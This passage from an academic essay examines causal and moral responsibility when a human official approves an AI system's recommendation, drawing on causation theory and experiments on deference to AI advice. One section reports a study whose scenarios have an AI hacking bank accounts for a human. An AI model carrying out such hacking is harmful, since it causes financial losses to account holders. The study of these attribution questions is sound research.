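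An explanation that cites reasons has the same problem. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Asked whether creaminess is better than sweetness, it replies that it is not, and that it chose the banana simply because the banana is creamy. Creaminess is its reason for choosing the banana, but doesn't explain why it preferred the banana to the pear. Similarly, if the officer gives the flat to the first family, the child's illness can be her reason for helping them without explaining why she passed over the other family. She may have done so because the system listed that family second.

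Ruth Chang argues that people can settle such choices by committing to one option, and that the commitment creates a new reason. An officer who looked at both families, saw that she could justify helping either, and committed to one would have made the choice her own in this sense. If she saw only the name at the top of the list, she would not have known there was a choice to make.

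## How much a recommendation contributed causally

The accounts of basing could not distinguish misled approval from endorsement, because the officer has the same thoughts in both. Causal tests can, because if the man had lived across the river, he would have kept his benefit under misled approval but not under endorsement. But these tests become unreliable when either of two things would have been enough to produce a refusal, which happens often when a person and a machine examine the same file.

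### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised by Michael Moore in 2024) traces the test's appeal to our interest in whether someone's act changed the outcome.

Under independent agreement, the officer writes "refuse" on her worksheet before she opens the recommendation. She would have refused the man without the recommendation, so the recommendation is not a but-for cause of the refusal, which seems right. But suppose she also trusts the system, and would have signed its recommendation if she hadn't had time to read the file. Then she would have refused him even without reading it, so her reading isn't a but-for cause either, even though it led her to refuse him.

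Moore calls this pattern pre-emption. One fire burns down a house before a second fire reaches it. In concurrent overdetermination, two fires merge and burn down the house together, and each was big enough to do it alone. Courts hold only the person who started the first fire liable in the pre-emption case, and both fire-starters liable in the concurrent case. Under the but-for test, however, neither fire caused the damage in either case. When an officer relies equally on the deposits and the recommendation, the case resembles the merging fires. Antony Honoré observes in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in the Law* (2005), that advice often contributes to a decision even though nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it.

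The result of the but-for test also depends on what we imagine in place of the recommendation. Under endorsement, an officer who saw no recommendation might have gone through the bank statements herself and found the deposits. If she had seen "grant" with a reassuring reason, she might have missed them. The recommendation to refuse would then be a but-for cause compared with a recommendation to grant, but not compared with no recommendation. The test is also very easy to pass. Only an officer can decide a claim, so her signature is a but-for cause of the refusal in all five versions, even the one where she never opens the file.

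One popular repair is the NESS test, which treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each of the merging fires counts as a cause under this test. Honoré reports the objection that the test requires reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, and that these are seldom available for human decisions.

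### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause makes such assumptions explicit. The user writes a model *M*, consisting of variables and equations for how each depends on the others, and a context *u*, which fixes the background facts. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the simplest version, in which *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold.

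1. Both happened: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ.
2. There is a set of other variables *W*, whose actual values are *w*, and an alternative value *x*′ such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. In words, if we change *X* while holding the variables in *W* at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
3. *X* is minimal. If *X* combines several events, no smaller combination of them meets the first two conditions.

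If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Freezing some facts deals with pre-emption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of frozen facts makes the bottle survive when we take his throw away.

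Independent agreement has the same structure. Let *O* = 1 if the officer reads the file and concludes "refuse", and *S* = 1 if the system recommends refusal. Let *F* = 1 if she falls back on the recommendation, which happens only if *S* = 1 and *O* = 0. She refuses (*D* = 1) if *O* = 1 or *F* = 1. In the actual case, *O*, *S* and *D* are 1 and *F* is 0. If we hold *F* at 0 and change *O* to 0, *D* becomes 0, so her reading is an actual cause of the refusal. Changing *S* to 0 leaves *D* at 1 whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so the recommendation is not an actual cause.

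For the officer who relies on both at once, we can drop *F* and let *D* = 1 if either *O* or *S* is 1. In Halpern's version, the cause is then the pair, and the officer's reading and the recommendation are each only part of it. The earlier versions of 2001 and 2005 let the user set *W* to values it did not actually have, and they count each as a cause in its own right. If the officer refuses only when her reading and the recommendation both favour refusal, each is a but-for cause and all three versions agree. The same holds for misled approval, where the refusal needed both the postcode, which produced the recommendation, and the deposits, which got the recommendation past her check.

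The choice of version also affects how much credit an agency can claim for human oversight. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives, but most people would deny that the antidote caused this. An officer's check of a correct recommendation is similar. On the earlier versions, the check causes the decision to be correct, because it would have mattered if the system had made a mistake. On Halpern's version, the check is at most part of a cause, together with the fact that the system made no mistake.

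Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. If we add variables that record whether a fire started from lightning, a dropped match or both, something that was only part of a cause can become a cause. Halpern regards this as a feature, since including such a variable suggests that the modeller cares how the fire started. But two auditors could agree about everything that happened in the benefits office and still disagree about whether the recommendation was a cause, because only one of them treats "refused on both grounds" as a separate kind of event. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

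### Degrees of responsibility

In these models, something either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) builds on the 2001 definition by giving each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

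Suppose the officer's own reading of the file, the system's recommendation and a colleague's note all point to refusal. How much each signal contributed causally to her decision depends on how many such signals she requires to refuse.

| Signals she requires | Other signals to change first (*k*) | Degree of each signal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

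These degrees can add up to more than 1, as in the last row, where they total 3. A degree of 1/3 for the recommendation therefore would not mean that the system accounted for a third of the decision.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring how many decisive combinations a party belongs to. Suppose that either the officer's reading or agreement between two screening programs is enough for a refusal, and that all three favour refusal. To save the man's benefit, we would have to change the officer's reading and one of the programs. The measure gives all three a degree of 1/2, although the officer belongs to both decisive combinations and each program to only one. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the parties could change sides and gives each party the fraction of orders in which its change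 tips the result. Here, the officer gets 2/3 and each program 1/6.

Degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given her beliefs before she acted. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, if a deferring officer thinks that 3% of recommendations are wrong and her signature is decisive, her degree of blame for a wrong decision is 0.03. Under misled approval, her degree of blame for a refusal based on postcode is zero if that possibility never occurred to her. A lawyer could reply that it should have, and Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from what a person ought to have known.

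Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the scale matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

### The chance that a recommendation made the difference

All these calculations assume someone knows what the officer would otherwise have done. Usually nobody does, but an agency can run an experiment. Suppose it takes files on which the system recommends refusal and hides the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of them. Officers refuse 90% of the claims when they see the recommendation and 60% when they don't. A man whose officer saw the recommendation and refused his claim asks whether the recommendation caused the refusal.

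He is asking for what Pearl calls the probability of necessity:

PN = P(*Y*ₓ′ = false | *X* = true, *Y* = true)

Here *X* is the officer seeing the recommendation, *Y* is a refusal, and *Y*ₓ′ is whether she would have refused without seeing it. So PN is the probability that she would have granted the claim without the recommendation, given that she saw it and refused.

The experiment can't measure this directly, because no officer decides the same claim both with and without the recommendation. But Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, show that it limits the possible values. Write *x* and *x*′ for seeing and not seeing the recommendation, and *y* and *y*′ for refusing and granting. Under random assignment,

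max[0, P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(*y*|*x*), P(*y*′|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*)

The lower limit is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and the upper limit is 0.40/0.90 = 0.44.

Out of 100 files, officers would refuse 90 if they saw the recommendation and 60 if they didn't, so the recommendation must turn at least 30 grants into refusals. The number could be higher, because the recommendation might also turn some refusals into grants. For example, a recommendation that mentions the deposits might lead an officer to look into them and find the loan letter. There can be at most ten such files, because officers who see the recommendation grant only ten claims. With ten such files, the recommendation would turn 40 grants into refusals. So between 30 and 40 of the 90 refusals depend on it.

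Monotonicity is the assumption that seeing the recommendation never turns a refusal into a grant. If it holds, PN is exactly 0.33. The assumption is plausible when officers see only the word "refuse", but less plausible when they also see a reason they can check.

The limits also assume that the man's file is like those in the experiment and that the percentages have no sampling error. They compare seeing the recommendation with seeing no recommendation, so they do not show what would have happened if the system had recommended "grant".

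Because even the upper limit is below one half, neither the man nor anyone else in his position can show from these figures that the recommendation probably made the difference. A court that asked of each claim separately whether it was more likely than not to be right would reject them all, even though 30 to 40 of every 90 people refused would have received the benefit without the recommendation. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk, and here the recommendation multiplies the risk of refusal by only 1.5.

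Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency applies to people whose officers saw no recommendation and granted their claims. It is the chance that such a person would have been refused if the officer had seen the recommendation, and here it lies between 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 1.

Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses measured characteristics of the cases to derive narrower limits. Suppose that half of the files are clear-cut, and officers refuse all of these with or without the recommendation. The other half are borderline, and officers refuse 80% of these with the recommendation and 20% without it. The overall refusal rates are still 90% and 60%, but PN is zero for someone with a clear-cut file and at least 0.75 for someone with a borderline one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of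 the causal structure can also narrow the limits.

Outside an experiment, officers may choose when to open the recommendation, perhaps only for files that puzzle them. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much such choices can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 in 1,000 who do not. The trial alone seems to suggest that the drug is probably not to blame for any particular death. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of the 1,000 users died, as did 28 of the 1,000 non-users. At the trial's rate, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the 28 non-users who died make up that whole number. So both users who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 1. An agency that wants to know what effect recommendations have in daily use may therefore need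 both an experiment and its ordinary records.

### Errors a human would have avoided

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also compare decisions made with and without AI, and then assign responsibility for individual errors. In their main set-up, an AI system decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. The blameworthiness of adopting this arrangement is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome φ, compared with leaving everything to the human:

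δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(φ = 1 | *M*ᵃ) − P(φ = 1 | *M*ᵃ′)}

Here *a* is the arrangement with AI and *a*′ is the human-only one. Qi and colleagues then discount the result if the AI saves money. That may be reasonable when judging a policy, but it would be hard to justify to a man who wrongly lost his benefit.

One method of assigning responsibility for an error depends on whether a human working alone would also have made it. If the human would not have, the error counts as avoidable, and the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible. If the human would have, the error counts as inevitable, and the human is responsible if the AI flagged the case, while the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not.

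They apply this to a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, using a dataset of 5,863 images. A weaker neural network stands in for the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, for the doctor. The combined system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the "doctor" alone. The combined system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable and 83 were inevitable and unflagged. The "doctor" was responsible only for the remaining two, which were inevitable and flagged.

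Flagging the 83 unflagged errors would not have prevented them, since the stronger network would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible because a responsible system should ask for help when help might be useful, though they concede that this may seem counterintuitive. They therefore attribute more than half of the errors to the AI based on a standard of good conduct rather than a causal difference.

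The framework fits approval less well. In the benefits office, every case goes to the officer, as if the system had flagged them all. The most worrying errors are those she makes by following the system but would have avoided alone. The framework has no separate category for these errors and counts them as avoidable. It assigns them to the AI and the designer on the grounds that consulting a human would have prevented them, but the officer was already consulted.

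### Free and informed approval

Some lawyers would trace the refusal back only to the officer who signed it. H. L. A. Hart and Honoré argued that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves an earlier person of responsibility, if the later person means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes how the House of Lords adopted this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where the supplier of a drug did not cause what followed because the user had chosen to inject himself.

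Honoré defends the principle partly by appealing to our sense of who we are. Without a limit like this, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to everyone who made it possible, including the student's parents and doctor. Modern law holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible, so in the benefits case the earlier party would be the system's developer or the agency that installed it.

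Moore lists further conditions that a later act must meet to break the causal chain in Anglo-American law. Among other things, the person who acts later must be seriously culpable, must act independently of any motive the first person supplied, and must not be acting under a legal duty.

Under independent agreement, the recommendation contributed nothing, so there is no causal chain to break. Endorsement fits the short formula best, because the officer knows about the deposits, thinks about them and freely decides to refuse. But she does not break the chain on Moore's conditions, because the law requires her to refuse people over the limit and she has done nothing culpable. The recommendation may also have supplied her motive. If the £600 was a loan repayment after all, the developer would prefer the short formula, under which her decision breaks the chain, and the officer would prefer Moore's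 conditions.

An officer who defers to the system acts freely, but she knows only about the system's record, and she acts because of the recommendation. It would be odd if the people who used that record to sell her the product were relieved of responsibility because she trusted it. An officer who approves the recommendation without reading it deliberately clears a queue but makes no deliberate choice about this man, so the principle does little to excuse the developer.

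How to treat a misled approval depends on what "informed" means. In *Field*, a man encouraged his victim to drink large amounts of whisky, intending the drink to kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking, but the trial judge told the jury that his decision was informed only if he also knew of the intention to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the false promise makes the swim more dangerous, whereas the man's intention did not change the whisky. The postcode is closer to the false promise because it changes what the officer is taking part in, from applying an income limit to treating people differently by address. She therefore does not seem informed in the relevant sense, although, unlike in both examples, perhaps no particular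 person misled her.

The article also argues that courts apply the formula inconsistently. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer carelessly shoots the hostage, the officer may be liable for negligence, but the gunman still counts as having caused the death, so both can be responsible. Similarly, an approver's carelessness need not relieve a developer of responsibility. This possibility arose in US employment law in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, where a manager acted on biased reports.

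### How people divide causality between humans and AI

Hart and Honoré wanted legal causation to follow ordinary judgement, so it matters how people actually judge causation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the study with the bank-hacking scenarios by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the human and the AI each caused the losses.

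The table shows mean ratings from two of the experiments. In each, the instructor either asks specifically for the hacking or asks only for money and lets the other party choose how to get it.

| Who instructs and who acts | Instruction | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs, AI acts | Hack bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| Human instructs, AI acts | Make money | 51 | 80 |
| AI instructs, human acts | Hack bank accounts | 84 | 56 |
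| AI instructs, human acts | Make money | 93 | 27 |

When the instruction specified hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whichever role the human had. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party, and in these two conditions the ratings for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. So people saw the human as more of a cause even where they thought the outcome depended about equally on both, a distinction the but-for test does not make.

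The third row is the closest to approval because the AI names a specific action and a human carries it out. But none of the scenarios had an approver, and hacking a bank is an obvious crime, while signing a refusal is part of an officer's job.

The ratings also depended on how the researchers described the machine. In another experiment, a human again asked only for money, but the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. The human's mean rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human had done the same thing. An agency might therefore make its officers seem less important by listing the components of its software. This supports Moore's doubt that legal responsibility should follow common opinion about what causes what.

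### Causes that are not reasons

Suppose three benefits offices run the experiment with hidden recommendations, and each finds a refusal rate of 90% when officers see the recommendation and 60% when it is hidden. In the first office, the recommendation prompts officers to read closely the bank statements they would otherwise have skimmed, and they refuse people because of what they find there. In the second, officers refuse because the system is usually right. In the third, the software preselects "refuse" whenever the system recommends it, and tired officers press "confirm" without looking.

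In all three offices, the chance that a refusal would not have happened without the recommendation is between 33% and 44%. But an applicant's income is the officer's reason for refusing him only in the first office, and in the third she has no reason that concerns him at all. The recommendation can cause a refusal without being anyone's reason for it, just as being startled can make an officer click "approve".

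A reason can also fail the but-for test. Under independent agreement, the deposits on the officer's worksheet are her reason for refusing the man even if, without them, she would have followed the system's recommendation and still refused him. To tell the three offices apart, an investigator would have to find out what the officers looked at and what they concluded from it, which their refusal rates don't show.

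## Whether people and AI systems state their real reasons

An investigator could ask the officers in those three offices what they looked at and what they concluded from it, and could also read the reason the system wrote for each file. Most inquiries have to start from these two kinds of testimony, because agencies rarely run experiments with hidden recommendations. Psychologists have studied people's stated reasons since the 1970s, and AI researchers began systematically testing models' stated reasons around 2023. Both people and models often give a sensible reason that played little part in the result.

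### Asking people why they decided

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

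A study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows is closer to an approver's work. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied several facts about her, such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students rated her and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The students' estimates closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Both groups were right about what affected ratings of her intelligence, but mostly wrong about what made her seem likeable or sympathetic.

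Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often apply a theory about what usually leads to such choices, and that observers hold the same theory. Good grades are a well-known reason to think someone intelligent, so the theory gives the right answer in that case. It would often be right in a benefits office too, where everyone knows that undeclared income leads to refusals. But an officer who approved a refusal without reading the file could give the same explanation just as easily once someone showed her the file.

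Critics have questioned how much these experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers found what influenced participants by comparing groups, which no participant could do. A student who read about the spilled coffee could not know how she would have rated the same woman without it. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair when they found no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only by setting the order of inspection, and the shoppers could truthfully deny choosing a pair because it was on the right.

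The distinction between motivating and explanatory reasons supports the critics. A shopper who wrongly believed that the last pair had a finer knit may have chosen it for that reason, much as Othello acted on the false belief that his wife had been unfaithful. If so, the experiment shows that the shopper did not know what caused her belief, not that she misreported her reason. The officer under misled approval is in the same position.

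The participants in a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues are harder to defend. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* describes how the researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. For three of each participant's 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

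Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. Counting every later sign of suspicion, the researchers put the detection rate at no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so on any theory of basing, earrings cannot have been his reason for choosing her. The researchers could not tell the false explanations from the true ones by their confidence, detail or emotion.

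Faces are easy to confuse, and participants had little at stake in choosing between them, but in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found a similar effect with moral opinions. They secretly reversed two of the statements on a questionnaire that participants had just filled in, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

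Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first took participants slowly back through the moment of choosing. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that some of the failure comes from how people are usually asked, but it doesn't show that participants' reasons were accurate, because the interview may have worked partly by fixing the chosen face in their memory.

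Asking the officer "Why did you refuse him?" at an appeal three months later is therefore a poor way to learn her real reason. The file is open in front of her, and she may cite the deposits because she can see them there, as people cited the earrings in the photograph. She is a better witness to what she did, such as which documents she opened and whether she redid the sum. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they attended to. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts most reliably while they are still having them, which is a reason to prefer the worksheet that the officer filled in under independent agreement.

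The least useful question to ask her is whether she would have refused him without the recommendation, because she never made that comparison and people overestimate what they would notice. When Johansson and colleagues described the card trick to participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have detected it. The dispositional test of what a decision rests on has the same problem if a colleague only asks the officer to imagine learning about the loan. It would be better to give her a file that contains the loan letter and see what she does.

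### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers can measure the influence of advice without asking people about it by randomly varying who receives it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations from résumés. They controlled the quality of the résumés, which signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of one race.

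Participants who received no AI advice, or advice that showed no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased advice, they chose candidates from the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, that figure comes from cases of severe bias, where the reviewers were only slightly less biased than the AI. HRD also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review. The experiment suggests that such a review may add very little protection against bias if the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first.

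None of these participants would have to work with the people they selected, and the résumés were deliberately similar in quality, which made it easier for the advice to change their choices. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before they began were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

An AI system can also give a reason with its recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested the effect of adding one, using entries to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries against five criteria. An evaluator saw the entry alone, the entry with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the entry with the recommendation and a written rationale. A timer counted down two and a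 half minutes for each entry.

Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions when they saw no recommendation, 73% when they saw only the recommendation, and 75% when they also saw the rationale, so most of the effect came from the word "pass" or "fail". The rationale mattered when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a subjective criterion, one that depended on opinion or gut instinct. Evaluators rejected 24% of these entries on their own, 44% with only the recommendation, and 56% with the rationale as well. By Tian and Pearl's lower limit, at least 57% of the rejections by evaluators who saw the rationale would not have happened without the AI's advice.

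The rationale made no significant difference on criteria that evaluators could check against the entry. This fits the idea that people accept a fluent reason more readily when they have nothing to check it against. Experts were no less susceptible than students. An officer deciding whether a claimant's illness is a "good reason" for a late application may therefore be easier to sway than one adding up deposits.

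*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper that covers 3,002 decisions, reports that evaluators given recommendations outperformed those working alone, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the 2026 version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people stopped making what the researchers call "productive overrides". As a result, they rejected more of the entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

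The rationales also left out part of the reason for each recommendation. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and a short explanation, then gave a percentage for how likely the entry was to meet the criterion. Lane and colleagues turned anything under 75% into "fail" because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. An entry at 70% therefore failed partly because of a threshold that GPT-4 had no part in choosing and that the rationale did not mention.

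Eye-tracking suggests how a rationale can displace checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were. But participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. If the same happens in a benefits office, an officer who sets out to endorse a recommendation may read mostly the explanation and little of the bank statements, and so drift towards deference while believing that she has examined the case.

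Decision-makers outside the laboratory sometimes follow advice much less. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must pay cash bail or may go free on a signature. A formula uses age and criminal history to score each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

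| Decision and form of advice | Agreement with the recommendation when hidden | Agreement when shown |
|---|---|---|
| All innovation decisions, bare recommendation | 54% | 73% |
| All innovation decisions, with rationale | 54% | 75% |
| Subjective rejections, bare recommendation | 24% | 44% |
| Subjective rejections, with rationale | 24% | 56% |
| Bail decisions, risk scores and recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

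Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. When the two disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. The judge was right to resist it, at least on the measures Ben-Michael and colleagues used, because always following it would have produced significantly more errors about who would miss court or commit a violent crime. Showing it to the judge did not change the error rate.

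This evidence comes from one county, but Dyevre's review *Man and machine* (2026) also concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The results may differ from those of the other experiments because a judge sees the defendant, handles such cases every week and probably knows most of the criminal history that goes into the score, while the evaluators at MIT Solve had a few minutes of training and a timer. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it would be rash to assume that the benefits officer would behave like either a judge or a student volunteer, though with forty files in her queue she may be closer to the student.

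People do not always have good reasons for resisting advice. Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl had an AI predict from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor, and showed participants which words it had relied on. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were about gender, such as "she", than when they were about the job. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The participants had noticed that the AI's reason was bad, but its recommendation could still be correct.

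### Following advice without believing it

The officer usually defers to the system because they think it is probably right. But Wilson and colleagues found that in some circumstances biased advice affected even people who thought it was poor or unimportant. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers an economic model of how this could happen, in which the recommendation is a default and people have something to lose by departing from it. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice and turns out to be wrong will face questions that a judge who followed the advice would not.

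In the benefits case, let *c*₁ be the cost of refusing a man who is entitled and *c*₂ the cost of paying a man who is not. If *p* is the probability that he is not entitled, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁ and granting has an expected cost of *p c*₂. The officer should grant the claim if

*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Now suppose the system recommends refusal. If she grants the claim and the man was not entitled, she suffers an additional loss Δ, which might be an audit or a reprimand. She will then grant only if

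*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

If each mistake carries a loss of 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold for refusing falls from a probability of 50% to 25%. Suppose she has read the loan letter and, after allowing for the system's disagreement with her, thinks there is a 30% chance that the man is over the limit. She refuses him because 30% is above the threshold, even though she believes he is probably entitled to his benefit.

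None of the five versions quite covers this. She refuses the claim because she would be in trouble if she granted it and were wrong. A letter citing undeclared income would misstate her reason, and so would one citing the system's track record, since she has already taken that into account and still disagrees. An agency could unintentionally create this situation by requiring a written justification for every override but none for an approval.

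McLaughlin and Spiess recommend that a system give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, so that the officer has no default to depart from and can use what she knows. In their model, this can improve decisions even though it gives the officer less information. They also show that if the officer has more to lose by departing from one recommendation than from another, the system should give that recommendation less often.

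There can also be pressure the other way, to reject an AI's advice. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, model a professional who wants to look competent and distinguish two sources of disagreement with an AI. In an attention difference, the AI has detected something she missed, such as a deposit on page nine. In a comprehension difference, both have taken the deposit into account but differ on whether it counts as income. Accepting a correction of the first kind does little harm to her reputation, while accepting one of the second kind suggests that the machine has better judgement than she does. A weak officer may therefore reject correct advice to look like a strong one.

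Their model implies that hiding the AI's reasons can make its advice more persuasive, because an officer who cannot see why it disagrees has to consider that she may have missed something. Lane and colleagues found the opposite for subjective criteria. The results are compatible because the model assumes a perfectly rational reader who sees the AI's actual inputs and how it weighed them, whereas the evaluators read persuasive prose under time pressure. Like the eye-tracking study, the model also suggests that someone who gets only a recommendation can have more reason to look at the evidence.

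### Measuring influence from an agency's records

Most agencies can calculate several measures of influence from their logs of what officers did. The most informative measure requires the officer to record her own judgement before she sees the advice. This comes close to showing what she would have decided on an individual file without the advice, and some of the evaluators at MIT Solve asked for it in interviews. However, recording a judgement first takes longer and changes the behaviour being measured. The officer may enter a guess because she knows the advice is one click away, or she may defend her first view more stubbornly because she has recorded it.

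If an agency records an officer's judgement before she sees the system's answer, it can calculate her switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which she ends up with the system's answer. An officer who initially disagrees with the system on 20 files and switches on 12 of them has a switch rate of 60%, which could reflect good or bad judgement. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) call a switch from a wrong answer to a right one a positive consultation, and the reverse a negative consultation.

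They used this distinction in an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with help from an AI. Explanations that made the system seem more transparent were directly associated with fewer harmful switches. But the explanations also increased people's trust in the system's competence and their tendency to hold it responsible, both of which were associated with more harmful switches. Helpful switches showed no comparable pattern. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of trust and responsibility and did not vary the two separately, so the causal order is less certain than the effect of the explanations themselves.

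A switch rate also leaves out every file on which the officer and the system agreed from the start. She might have been about to look for an innocent explanation of the deposits, then stopped when she saw that the system also recommended refusal. The recommendation would then have changed what she did, and perhaps the outcome, without the log showing any influence.

For numerical judgements, psychologists use the weight of advice:

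weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first estimates the man's income at £1,400 a month, the system estimates £2,000 and she settles on £1,850, she has moved £450 of the £600 towards the system's figure, so the weight is 450/600 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that an officer compromises on every file, or that she accepts the advice completely on half of them and ignores it on the rest. A weight of 1 does not show whether she endorsed the figure or deferred to the system, because she might have adopted it after finding the deposits or without looking for them.

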